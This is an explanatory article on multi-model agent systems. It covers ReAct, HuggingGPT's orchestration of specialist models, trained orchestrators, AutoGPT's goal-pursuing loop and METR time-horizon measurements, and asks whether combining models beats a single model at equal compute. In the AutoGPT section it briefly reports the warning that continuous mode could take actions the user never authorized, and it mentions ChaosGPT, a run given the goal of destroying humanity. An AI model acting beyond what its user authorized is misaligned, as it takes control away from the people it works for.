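# Multi-model agent systems: HuggingGPT, AutoGPT, Reflexion, and whether combining models yields superior skills

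## What it means to combine models, and what to compare the result with

A multi-model agent system is a program that uses one or more language models to work on a task over many steps, usually with help from other models or ordinary software. It may split a question up, hand a piece of it to an image model, run a web search, check the draft and try again, whereas a plain chatbot answers in one go. Developers build these systems hoping they will do things the model inside cannot do by itself, and researchers have argued since 2023 about how often that happens.

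On 14 March 2023 OpenAI introduced GPT-4, a much stronger model than its predecessors. Three systems from the same month set the pattern for later agent systems. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model that directs specialist models. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes one that writes notes on its own failures before it tries again. On 30 March the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, an open-source program that runs a model in a loop to pursue a goal the user types in.

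### The basic terms and the basic loop

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing to predict what comes next. They also train current models to accept images or sound and to reason at length before answering. Models process text in tokens, which average roughly three quarters of an English word, and token counts are the usual measure of cost. The prompt is the text the model receives, and a call is one prompt and the model's continuation of it. The context window is the most text a model can take into account at once. In 2023 this limit was so tight that Shen and colleagues could not fit descriptions of all the relevant models into one prompt, so they listed only the most popular ones of the right type.

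A model retains nothing from one call to the next. If step five depends on step two, the scaffold has to put the output of step two back into the prompt. The scaffold is the ordinary program around the model that supplies prompts, tools and memory, and runs the loop. It also carries out tool calls. A model that produces only text cannot search the web, but the prompt can specify a format for requesting a search. When the scaffold finds a line in that format in the model's output, it runs the search and pastes the result into the next prompt.

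An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Willison (2025), a software developer, recorded a shorter definition from a workshop at the AI company Anthropic: "models using tools in a loop". Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes more strictly between workflows, where the programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance, and agents, where the model decides what to do next. By that distinction, HuggingGPT is closer to a workflow because its four stages always come in the same order, but Shen and colleagues call it an agent, and the rest of the field uses the term about this loosely.

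*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out the standard form of the loop. An agent normally picks from a set of actions A that change or query its surroundings. *ReAct* enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all text. A piece of text from L, called a "thought", has no effect outside the model and returns no observation; it only lengthens the context from which the model picks its next action. For answering questions, *ReAct* allows three actions: `search`, which returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page; `lookup`, which returns the next sentence on that page containing a given word; and `finish`, which submits the answer.

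Consider an invented question, "What age did the designer of the Marrow Bridge turn in the year it opened?" The model writes a thought that it needs the designer's name and the opening year, then the action `search[Marrow Bridge]`. The scaffold returns an observation that Edith Calloway designed the bridge, which opened in 1931. The model notes in its next thought that her birth year is missing. `search[Edith Calloway]` returns five sentences about her career, none with a date, so the model tries `lookup[born]` and gets a sentence that gives 1889. It does the subtraction in a last thought and ends the run with `finish[42]`. The run took four calls, and each had to process the question and everything after it, so a loop uses more compute than its number of steps suggests.

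Yao and colleagues tested the loop with PaLM-540B, a Google model, on two sets of questions. On Fever, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, the loop got 60.9% right, and a single call with step-by-step reasoning got 56.3%. On HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from two or more articles, the single call scored higher, 29.4% to 27.4%, even though it had no access to Wikipedia. In a sample of the loop's HotpotQA failures, 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful and 47% from reasoning errors, including cases where the model kept repeating the same thought and action. The single call failed mostly by making up facts, so even the simplest combination, one model plus a search box, fixed one weakness but introduced another.

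*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes *ReAct*'s explanation of its gains. It traces success on AlfWorld, a text game of household chores, to worked examples in the prompt that closely resemble the task at hand, and reports that trivial changes to those examples, such as synonyms, affect the results. This challenges the idea that writing thoughts between actions gives a model a general skill in planning. The loop is still usable as software, and Reflexion used it as its acting component.

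### Four kinds of combination

People use "multi-model" and "multi-agent" for arrangements that have little in common. In HuggingGPT, a language model acts as the controller, splitting a request into subtasks and assigning them to specialist models, each built for one kind of task, such as finding objects in a picture. The controller handled only text, so it could not answer a question about a photograph without another model. These models are different from one another and mostly cannot do each other's jobs.

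AutoGPT, like ReAct, runs one model in a loop with tools that are ordinary software, such as a web browser or a file store.

In self-critique, a model assesses its own output and uses the assessment to revise that output or guide a new attempt. Shinn and colleagues describe Reflexion in terms of three models: an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that turns the score into written advice for the next attempt. One language model can fill all three roles under different prompts, and on some tasks a hand-written rule scores the attempt instead.

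A team, which the literature calls a "multi-agent system", is two or more language-model agents that exchange messages or pool their answers. Some teams have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns the work and merges the results. Others use debate, in which each agent reads the other agents' answers and revises its own. The members may be different models or copies of one model with different instructions.

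"Multi-model" is a loose label, since a loop with tools and a self-critique system may each contain only one model. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) classify both as single-agent systems because one model makes all the decisions in one sequential loop. By their definition, even HuggingGPT has only one agent, which uses other neural networks as tools.

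Researchers also disagree about whether separate copies of one model count as a team. Suppose five copies answer a question separately and a program takes the most common answer. Kim and colleagues include agents that work in isolation and pool their outputs among their multi-agent designs. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a method for comparing such systems fairly, treats the five-copy vote as a baseline that a team has to beat, because no copy reads what another has written. A good score from the vote could therefore be credited to teams or to the single model, depending on the definition.

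### Three baselines

The claim that combining models gives "superior skills" can mean any of these:

1. The system beats a single call to its model.
2. The system beats its best component working alone.
3. The system beats one model that has the same compute.

A single call to one model is the easiest baseline and a common choice. Reflexion's best-known result, 91% on a set of programming problems compared with an earlier 80% for GPT-4, uses this baseline. The comparison can be enough for a developer who only wants a better product and accepts the cost. But it doesn't show whether the combination caused the improvement, since one model also tends to improve when it can use more tokens.

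Comparing a system with its best component matters when the components differ in strength, because a system can easily beat its average component and still lose to its best one. The comparison is nearly uninformative for a controller with specialist models. A text-only model cannot find objects in a photograph and an object detector cannot write a reply, so the system outperforms either one alone on a task that requires both. The system can do a wider range of tasks, but this doesn't quite seem like a new skill, since each part does what it could already do.

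A more demanding comparison is at equal compute, where each system gets the same budget of tokens or steps. One model can use a larger budget by reasoning for longer or by self-consistency, which samples several answers and takes the most common. Yao and colleagues ran a similar baseline in 2022. A vote over 21 sampled answers scored 33.4% on HotpotQA, six points above their loop, and 60.4% on Fever, half a point below it. However, generating 21 full answers may well use more compute than a loop of a few steps.

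The scores in this example are invented. A developer starts with model A, adds the somewhat stronger model B, and builds a debating team from two copies of A and one of B. The agents answer, read each other's answers, answer again and take a majority vote.

| System | Tokens per question | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, one call | 1,000 | 60 |
| Model B, one call | 1,000 | 66 |
| Team of A, A and B, two rounds | 9,000 | 70 |
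| Model B, nine answers and a vote | 9,000 | 74 |

The team scores ten points higher than the model the developer started with and four points higher than its best member. But when that member gets the team's budget and takes a vote over nine answers, it beats the team by four points. Someone who never ran that vote would report in good faith that the debate works.

The nine comes from counting tokens. Say the question takes 500 tokens and an answer another 500. In the opening round three calls cost 3,000. In the next round each agent reads the question and two peers' answers and then writes its own, which makes 2,000 tokens per agent and 6,000 in all. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the general rule for a debate of K agents over T rounds in which each agent reads only its peers' latest answers. The number of single answers that cost the same is

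KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one call. With K = 3, T = 2 and r = ½ this comes to 9. Matching three debaters with three sampled answers would have given the single model a third of the team's budget.

A team and its baseline often can't be given exactly equal compute, so what a result can show depends on which used more. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, a baseline rules out a gain from communication if it uses no more compute than the team and scores at least as well. To claim a gain, the team has to beat a baseline that used at least as much compute. *PACE* works through an example from a study by Choi and colleagues. Across 14 pairings of a model with a test, a single run averaged 67.0%, a debate among five agents averaged 71.5%, and a simple vote over the debaters' answers from before the debate averaged 74.7%. The vote necessarily uses less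 compute than the debate, so the debate's apparent gain of 4.5 points over a single run cannot be due to the debating.

"The same compute" also needs a unit. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six: reasoning tokens, all tokens, money, waiting time, number of independent samples, and calls to tools or checkers. No comparison can hold all six equal. A team of models working in parallel may finish well before a single model that uses the same number of tokens in sequence, and if the models have different prices, the same number of tokens will cost different amounts.

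### Where the two main positions part

One position is that combining models creates abilities that none of them has alone. Splitting a long task among agents gives each one a short context, and agents that make different mistakes can correct one another.

The opposing position is that most of the reported gains come from extra computation, and that one strong model given the same amount of computation does as well or better. A message between agents can contain only information its sender already had, so dividing the work can lose information but not create any.

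There are proofs in favor of both single agents and teams, and Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, trace much of the contradiction to what each side holds fixed. Tran and Kiela (2026) argue for the single agent in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They assume that the agent makes perfect use of its context, and they accept that a team may match or beat it when that assumption fails. Tang and colleagues prove that a team's advantage grows with the length of the task, but they let the team make several calls on each step where the single agent makes one.

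That leaves four questions that proofs alone will not settle. One concerns outside feedback, meaning information on success that does not come from the model's own judgment, such as a test result or a correct answer. If a combined system can run its code against tests and a bare model cannot, the system's advantage may come from the tests rather than from combining models. *PACE* deals with this by giving the checker to both sides of the comparison.

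Studies that match compute budgets still disagree about whether teams of agents do better than a single agent. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports no advantage for a team given the same number of model calls, but *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) finds that well-tuned teams are more efficient than single-agent methods at matched compute.

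Voting cannot correct a mistake that every model makes, and copies of one model are likely to share many mistakes. Different models may make different mistakes, but a mixed team usually has to include some weaker models, and it is not obvious whether the gain from diversity outweighs the loss from including them.

The last question is reliability. If each step in a chain succeeds 95% of the time and nothing catches the errors, a chain of 20 steps succeeds about 36% of the time. Every extra agent adds a handover where information can be lost. It also adds a chance to check the work, but whether that helps depends on how good the check is.

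## How HuggingGPT directs specialist models

In spring 2023, a user could give HuggingGPT a photograph of a person and get back a new picture of someone else in the same pose, with a spoken description. Neither the text-only controller nor any of the specialist models it called could have done this alone, which makes HuggingGPT about the best early case for the view that combining models gives a system abilities its parts lack.

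Shen and colleagues' HuggingGPT uses a language model to choose specialist models by reading their descriptions on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Plain text can therefore link programs that otherwise have nothing in common. To give the system another ability, a developer only has to add a description, without retraining anything. The language model also works out the order in which the models should run, such as a pose detector before an image generator, which the specialist models can't do themselves.

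### The four stages

The first stage is planning. The prompt contains the user's request, a list of the 24 task types that HuggingGPT supports, a few worked examples and a template. The controller returns a list of tasks in JSON, a text format for structured data, and each task has four fields:

- `task` is the type of task, such as object detection.
- `id` is the task's number.
- `dep` lists the tasks that must finish first, or −1 if there are none.
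- `args` holds the inputs, which are text or the location of an image, sound or video file.

A task often needs a file that another task has not produced yet, so the controller writes a placeholder in `args`. For example, `<resource>-0` stands for the output of task 0.

Shen and colleagues give the example of a request to detect a person's pose in a photograph, generate a new image from that pose and a line of text, and describe the new image aloud. The controller split this request into six tasks. The table shows them in the template. The file name and text are invented, and the dependencies follow from what each task needs.

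| id | task | dep | args |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | pose detection | −1 | image: `photo.jpg` |
| 1 | image from pose and text | 0 | text: "a man playing chess"; image: `<resource>-0` |
| 2 | object detection | 1 | image: `<resource>-1` |
| 3 | image classification | 1 | image: `<resource>-1` |
| 4 | image captioning | 1 | image: `<resource>-1` |
| 5 | text to speech | 4 | text: `<resource>-4` |

The controller added tasks 2, 3 and 4, which the user had not requested, because a text-only model needs information about the picture as text before it can describe it.

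The next stage is model selection. For each task, the scaffold keeps the models of the right type, ranks them by downloads and puts the descriptions of the top K into a second prompt. The controller then outputs the name of one model and a reason for choosing it.

In the execution stage, the scaffold runs each task once the tasks it depends on have finished, replacing each placeholder with the real file just before the task starts. In this example, it would run task 0, then task 1, then tasks 2, 3 and 4 in parallel, and it could start the speech as soon as the caption was ready. It uses locally installed models where it can, because they are faster, and Hugging Face's servers for the rest.

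The controller writes the reply from the request, the plan, the chosen models and all their results. This takes some judgment because the specialists' results can conflict. In one of the paper's examples, the user asked what animal was in a picture and what it was doing. The classifier returned "tiger" with 89% confidence, but the captioning model described a striped zebra lying on a rock. The controller sensibly chose the tiger and left out the zebra. However, it wrongly gave 77.8% as the confidence that the animal was lying down. The question-answering model had returned 74% for "laying down" and 83% for "sitting".

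### How well it worked

Three human experts judged HuggingGPT on 130 requests. With GPT-3.5 as the controller, the final result satisfied the request 63.08% of the time. The paper also reports passing rates of 91.22% for planning and 93.89% for model selection. According to its appendix, though, passing only means that the plan or chosen model can run, so a plan that does the wrong thing can still pass. The experts separately scored whether the choices made sense, which the paper calls "rationality", and GPT-3.5 got 78.47% for its plans and 84.29% for its selections. If the two kinds of error are independent, both choices make sense about 66% of the time. That is close to the 63.08% of requests satisfied, so I would guess most failures began before any specialist model ran.

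The system's success depended heavily on the controller, because good specialists are of little use if the controller cannot plan. With Vicuna-13b, an open model of the time, as the controller, the system resolved 15.64% of the requests. With Alpaca-13b, it resolved 6.92%.

Shen and colleagues wrote each test request around three to five task types from the list and discarded combinations that gave them no new request. These requests test how well HuggingGPT handles the kind of job it was designed for, but they are less informative about what users would ask of it.

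The HuggingGPT paper also tests planning on its own. Expert annotators wrote reference plans for 46 complex requests, 24 with tasks in a sequence and 22 with tasks that branch or merge. GPT-4 reached 41.36% accuracy on the sequences and 58.33% on the branching plans, compared with 18.18% and 20.83% for GPT-3.5. These sets are so small that a single request moves a score by more than four points. It's also not quite clear what "accuracy" means here, because the paper defines it as an exact match for requests with one task and elsewhere uses GPT-4 to judge branching plans. GPT-4 also wrote the reference plans for a larger set of 3,497 requests, so scores on that set measure agreement with GPT-4.

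A bigger gap is that the planning scores depend only on the types of task, not on their arguments. In one of the paper's demonstrations, a user asks for an edge drawing of a photograph, and then for a new image based on that drawing and the words "a photo of a zoo". The printed plan for the second request has the right task type, so it would count as correct under the planning metric, even though its input is the original photograph instead of the drawing.

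### New ability or wider coverage

Every results table in the paper compares different controllers or different sets of prompt examples, and none compares HuggingGPT with the best single model. The experiments show that a language model can direct specialist models and that a better language model does it better. They don't test whether the combination outperforms a single model on a task that both can attempt.

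HuggingGPT's clear contribution was coverage of images, sound and video, and developers have since built much of that coverage into single models. Such a model has an advantage over a text-only controller, which receives only captions, labels and bounding boxes instead of the picture. If the captioning model mistakes a tiger for a zebra, the controller can't check the image.

Newer controllers reflect this change. In *SciOrch*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller that reads images and sends parts of scientific questions to commercial models that also read images. In 2023 the controller had to find a model that could accept the input. Now it often has to choose among several capable models with different strengths and prices, which makes it possible to compare the combined system with the best single model.

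### What remained hard

Besides the small context window, Shen and colleagues list three limits. The plan depends on the language model and may not be workable or optimal. The system is slow because it calls the controller several times. The controller also sometimes fails to follow the required format or gives a wrong answer, which can break the surrounding program.

Planning a chain of tool calls was still difficult three years after HuggingGPT. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) tested 57 language models on tasks that need several tool calls, and the highest accuracy was 43.75%. On plans that mix sequential and parallel calls, as the pose request does, the highest was 25%. These figures are from April 2026, and newer models may do better.

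Part of the difficulty is that HuggingGPT writes its whole plan before seeing any result. AutoGPT chooses one step at a time, which Shen and colleagues thought would need far more calls and could end in an endless loop, though they didn't claim that either approach was better. *AgentOrch* (2026) studies how close a plan fixed in advance can come to working step by step. Letting a model revise its plan after errors helped all eight models tested. For three of them, error messages from a check before anything ran were enough to recover 75.5% of the gain. Much of the trouble was therefore in how the plan specified each call and passed data between calls, which HuggingGPT's planning scores did not cover.

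*E³-Orch* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle course. Its controller sets an intermediate goal, plans a small set of tasks for it with dependencies much like HuggingGPT's, runs them, and looks at the results before setting another goal.

Choosing models by their descriptions and download counts has weaknesses. Developers describe their own models, and one wrote, in a description HuggingGPT used, that the model "is just better at everything". Download counts are a rough measure of quality, as Shen and colleagues partly acknowledge, and a new model starts with none. Longer context windows have made room for more descriptions, but *SAGE* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models accept at most 128 tools and that smaller open models can struggle to pick the right one as the list grows.

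In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) replaced the developers' descriptions with ones based on test results. They ran each language model on ten sample tasks, then had another model write the description from the tasks, transcripts and outcomes. These descriptions are more useful to a controller than download counts. The entry for Qwen3-32B, an open model, lists mathematics and biology as strengths and exact chemical names as a weakness.

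### Training a small model to direct larger ones

Su and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, also stopped relying on a general-purpose model as the controller. In a pilot on 300 hard questions, they prompted two such models to delegate. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, passed the work to GPT-5 in 73% of cases, and GPT-5 called itself or the cheaper GPT-5-mini in 98%. Su and colleagues regard both patterns as biases, but the prompt asked for the best results at the lowest cost, so GPT-5 may partly have been following instructions when it called GPT-5-mini.

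They then trained Qwen3-8B for the job with reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely when they lead to a higher reward. The result, Orchestrator-8B, works in a loop of up to 50 turns. At each turn it can search, run code, or send a subproblem to another language model. The reward for a complete run τ is

R(τ) = M(τ) · P if the run solves the task, and 0 if it does not.

M(τ) lists how often the run used each tool, whether the answer was right, and the money and time spent, with lower spending scoring higher. The training program rescales each entry to between 0 and 1 across a batch of runs. P gives the weight that a user places on each entry. A cheap run with a wrong answer earns nothing, so the controller can't do well simply by saving money. Training then compares runs on the same task through

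A(τ) = (R(τ) − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R),

and favors the choices made in runs with a positive A. Su and colleagues also varied the available tools and their prices from one training example to the next, so that the controller would have to read the descriptions instead of memorizing one favorite.

They tested it on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of expert-level questions, and they used only those without images. FRAMES questions each need facts from two to fifteen Wikipedia articles. In τ²-Bench, a model uses tools to help users with telecom, retail and airline problems. In the table, "basic tools" are search, code and task-specific functions, and cost and time are averages over HLE and FRAMES.

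| Controller and what it can call | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost (US cents) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools and other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5, basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5, tools and other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |
| Orchestrator-8B, tools and other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

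Most of the improvement from 4.7 to 37.1 on HLE comes from access to stronger models, since untrained Qwen3-8B already scores 30.6 with that access. Training adds 6.5 points and cuts the cost by two thirds. Access to other models doesn't always help, and GPT-5 did much worse when it could delegate to them.

Orchestrator-8B beats GPT-5 with basic tools by two to two and a half points on each test, for less than a third of the money. This comparison matters most for the claim about combining models, and it is stronger evidence than anything in the HuggingGPT paper because the single model cost more and still scored lower. The price difference is harder to dismiss than the accuracy margin, which I wouldn't give much weight. OpenAI reports 84.2 for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, above Orchestrator-8B's score, but Su and colleagues could only reproduce 77.7. They also trained their controller for this sort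 of work and used GPT-5 without further training.

### Tests by other groups

Su and colleagues tested Orchestrator-8B with language models absent from its training, since a controller tuned to one set of models might fail with another. It scored 22.0 on HLE and 73.8 on FRAMES at a cost of 34.8 cents. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the new models, had scored 19.8 and 63.5 with basic tools at 76.2 cents.

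*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favorable result. Yuan, Xiong and colleagues ran the released controller with three mid-sized open models and their own set of tools, without retraining it for them. The controller averaged 66.21% over eight tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. That was slightly less than the 66.88% that GPT-OSS-20B, the best of the three models, averaged on its own by sampling eight answers and taking a vote.

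Yuan and colleagues' own controller, with half as many parameters, averaged 70.48%. With three larger models not used in its training, it scored 86.52% on the mathematics tests, compared with 84.93% for the best single model with voting. So a trained controller can beat voting, at least by a little. However, they counted tokens only for the rival controllers, so it is unclear whether voting had an equal token budget.

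In *SciOrch*, Guo and colleagues report 56.66% on 240 science questions, 3.74 points above the strongest single model, Gemini-3-Pro. That difference is nine questions and could plausibly be luck. On one of the two question sets, Gemini-3-Pro got 42% right, but at least one of three models had the right answer for 74% of the questions, which is their estimate of what a perfect controller might achieve. The trained controller reached 49.30% on its test questions from that set, so it evidently often failed to identify which model had the right answer.

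Liu and colleagues found larger gains over single agents. On GAIA, a set of research tasks for assistants, their controller scored 45.7% when directing GPT-5-mini, compared with 29.1% for GPT-5-mini in a ReAct loop. But their main table doesn't include a vote over repeated runs, and the best rival controller, which was also trained, scored 43.1%. All four groups tested models that newer ones have since surpassed, and a controller's advantage may shrink or grow as the models it directs improve.

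### What a controller still buys

The best-supported benefit is lower cost, because a controller can call the expensive model only for the steps that need it. Orchestrator-8B called GPT-5 an average of 1.6 times per task, while Claude Opus 4.1 in the same role called it 6.2 times. The controller itself can also be cheap. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained to direct 21 agents on formal planning problems cost about 1/45 as much per task as GPT-5-mini in that role, counting only the cost of directing.

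It is less certain whether a controller needs an explicit penalty for spending. When Liu and colleagues removed their penalty, token costs rose by 24 to 82% and scores fell by less than two points. But Guo and colleagues tried a penalty early on and saw no meaningful savings.

A controller also lets users choose which tools and models handle their work. Su and colleagues give the example of an employee with confidential files who wants to use local search and models that run on the company's own machines. Orchestrator-8B followed such preferences better than the prompted models did. On HLE, it scored 46.7 on a measure that combines correct answers with adherence to the user's preferences, while the next best model scored 40.2.

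Splitting up the work also lets a system check results between steps. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant whose controller may only issue structured decisions, such as which tool to call. Ordinary code can check the identifiers and sources in the tool results before a different model writes the reply. HuggingGPT had no such check on what its specialists returned. This check would not have caught the invented confidence figure for the tiger, because that error first appeared in the reply.

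## How AutoGPT pursues a goal in a loop

AutoGPT runs essentially the same loop as ReAct, choosing one command at a time. Toran Bruce Richards added a memory that persists beyond the context window, and he let the user state a goal once and then leave the program to pursue it.

### One turn of the program

The user starts by typing a name for the agent, a role and up to five goals. The program came with the example of Entrepreneur-GPT, whose role was to develop and run businesses, with goals that included raising the user's net worth. The scaffold puts this text at the top of every prompt, followed by a list of commands. In the early versions the model could search Google, open a web page, read and write files, run Python code, start another agent for a simple subtask, or declare the task complete. The prompt also includes instructions to save important information to files, since little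 of it will stay in the context, and to finish in as few steps as possible.

The model replies in JSON, the format HuggingGPT uses for its plans. Suppose a user in the invented town of Harrowdale sets up an agent with three goals: find three walks under 10 km, check that a bus stops near the start of each, and write the list to a file. The first reply might look like this:

```json
{
  "thoughts": {
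    "text": "I need a list of walks near Harrowdale.",
    "reasoning": "The first goal asks for three walks and I have none.",
    "plan": "- search for walks\n- open a page with distances\n- check buses",
    "criticism": "I should not open more pages than I need.",
    "speak": "I will search for walks near Harrowdale."
  },
  "command": {
    "name": "google",
    "args": { "input": "walks near Harrowdale under 10 km" }
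  }
}
```

The scaffold acts only on `command`. The fields under `thoughts` work like ReAct's thoughts and can only influence later replies. The format requires a `criticism` in every reply, which builds in a little self-critique, although nothing makes the model act on it.

The search returns some links, and the scaffold adds them to the next prompt. On the second turn, the model issues `browse_website` with the address of a walking club's page and a question about distances and buses. Early versions sent the page's text to the cheaper GPT-3.5 for a summary, so AutoGPT often used two models even though only one made the decisions. Here the summary lists three walks of suitable length but doesn't mention buses.

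On the third turn, the model's output correctly identifies bus information as still missing, and the model searches for "walks near Harrowdale with bus stop". The top result is the walking club's page again. If the model opens it, it will get the same summary, without bus information, and the same reason to search again. The `criticism` field may well contain a resolution to stop repeating searches, but the repetition can continue because the scaffold checks whether a command is valid, not whether it is new.

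The memory doesn't reliably prevent this. In the April 2023 versions, the scaffold stored each reply and its result with an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Before each call, it looked up the stored entries closest to the latest messages, pasted them into the prompt, and filled the remaining space with recent history. An agent working on walks therefore gets back its old notes about walks, but the lookup doesn't take into account whether a step is finished.

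### Approval and continuous mode

By default, the program shows the user the model's thoughts and proposed command, then waits. The user can type `y` to approve it, `y -5` to approve five commands in a row, or `n` to quit. Any other text goes to the model as feedback. In the Harrowdale example, a user who types "try the bus company's timetable" stops the agent from repeating itself. Supervised runs are therefore a poor measure of the program's ability, since some of the success may be due to the user's help.

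Continuous mode removes the pause. The documentation advised against using it, warning that the program could run forever or do things its user would not have authorized. In April 2023, an anonymous user ran AutoGPT in this mode under the name ChaosGPT and gave it goals that included destroying humanity.

### Why people were excited, and what went wrong

A chatbot can explain how to research a market, but the user still has to do the research. AutoGPT's supporters saw it as a way to make the same general model do such work itself: search, write files, run code and read error messages. AutoGPT needed no extra training, so a better model would improve it immediately. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared one call to a language model with one computer instruction, in that programmers can string many together into a program.

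Users soon complained that agents went in circles, as in the third turn above, and lost track of the goal. The scaffold repeated the goals in every prompt, but no part of the program recorded which ones the agent had met. The model had to infer its progress from whatever the memory returned, so it could redo finished work or get sidetracked by a subgoal of its own. Mistakes also compound over a long run.

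Each turn of the loop also cost money. OpenAI charged 3 cents per 1,000 prompt tokens and 6 cents per 1,000 output tokens for the standard version of GPT-4. At those prices, a turn with 3,500 prompt tokens and 500 output tokens cost 13.5 cents. Fifty such turns cost $6.75, even if the agent stopped making progress on the tenth.

### An early test, with a second opinion

Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, measured AutoGPT's performance on two tasks without a person guiding each step. The first, WebShop, is a simulated online store with 1,181,436 products from Amazon. The agent gets a request, such as one for a faux-leather storage box of a certain size under a certain price, and succeeds only if it buys a product that meets every requirement. They used the first 50 requests, mainly because GPT-4 was expensive. The second task was AlfWorld, the text game of household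 chores, with 134 games.

In both, Yang and colleagues entered the request as AutoGPT's goal and presented each possible action as a tool. Tool descriptions alone worked badly, so they added one to three examples. They compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and the open model Vicuna in the same scaffold. Their baselines were small models trained for each task by imitation learning, which means copying demonstrations.

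They also tested a new method called additional opinions. At each step, the small trained model proposes an action, and the scaffold adds it to the prompt as a suggestion that the language model should consider but need not follow. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model in AutoGPT | WebShop, alone | WebShop, one suggestion | AlfWorld, alone | AlfWorld, one suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
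| GPT-4 | 24.0 | 30.0 | 48.5 | 51.5 |
| Claude | 14.0 | 24.0 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 7.5 | 3.0 |

Vicuna scored zero on both tasks, and on WebShop, at least, this was because it could not produce replies in the required format. The trained models on their own completed 22.7% of WebShop and 30.6% of AlfWorld. They had more steps than AutoGPT, with 100 against 20 on WebShop and 50 against 35 on AlfWorld.

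GPT-4 leads the trained model by a wide margin on AlfWorld, but by less than one request out of 50 on WebShop. Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that AutoGPT has potential for practical use. That seems generous, because the agent got 22 of its 34 purchases wrong.

With five suggestions at each step, GPT-4 completed 16 WebShop requests (32%), up from 12 on its own. The combination outperformed both GPT-4 and the trained model alone, whereas Claude and GPT-3.5 with suggestions scored within about three points of the trained model alone. But GPT-4 also bought more often with suggestions, so its wrong purchases rose from 22 to 27, and the share of its purchases that were right rose only slightly, from 35.3% to 37.2%. The suggestions seem to have helped mostly by getting GPT-4 to buy something before it ran out of steps.

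A weaker model can still help a stronger one when it has information the stronger one lacks. The WebShop model had learned from demonstrations and could use product images, which the language models could not see. The content of its advice also mattered, since random suggestions cut GPT-3.5's success rate from 12% to 6%.

On AlfWorld the advice was often useless, because the trained agent tended to repeat one move, such as going to the same shelf, dozens of times. GPT-4 rejected 85.4% of the suggestions and completed 69 games instead of 65. GPT-3.5 rejected 76.9%, but it followed enough bad suggestions to get stuck and completed four games instead of ten. Adding a second model therefore helps only if the first can distinguish good advice from bad.

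The results depended heavily on the model. In the same scaffold, without suggestions, GPT-4 completed 65 household games and GPT-3.5 completed ten. Yang and colleagues did not run GPT-4 in a simpler loop, so their results can't show what AutoGPT's plan, criticism or memory contributed.

### Newer models in simple loops

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has followed a similar comparison across several years. It measures a model by its time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, staff first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set, usually by timing people. They then run the agent on every task and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. In symbols,

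p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the expert needs, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent should succeed half the time. A horizon of two hours describes the difficulty of the tasks. It doesn't mean that the agent runs for two hours, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

METR (2026) published the first four estimates below in January, before correcting its method in March. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

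| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The scaffolds changed little while the horizon grew about two-hundredfold, so the growth must come mainly from the models. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, most models in the earlier measurements ran in the same simple METR scaffold. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, attributes the growth mostly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, and also to better reasoning and tool use. An agent stuck on the walking club's page lacks this ability to adapt, and AutoGPT's `criticism`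 field was an attempt to get it from a prompt.

The exact horizons are less reliable than the direction of the trend. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

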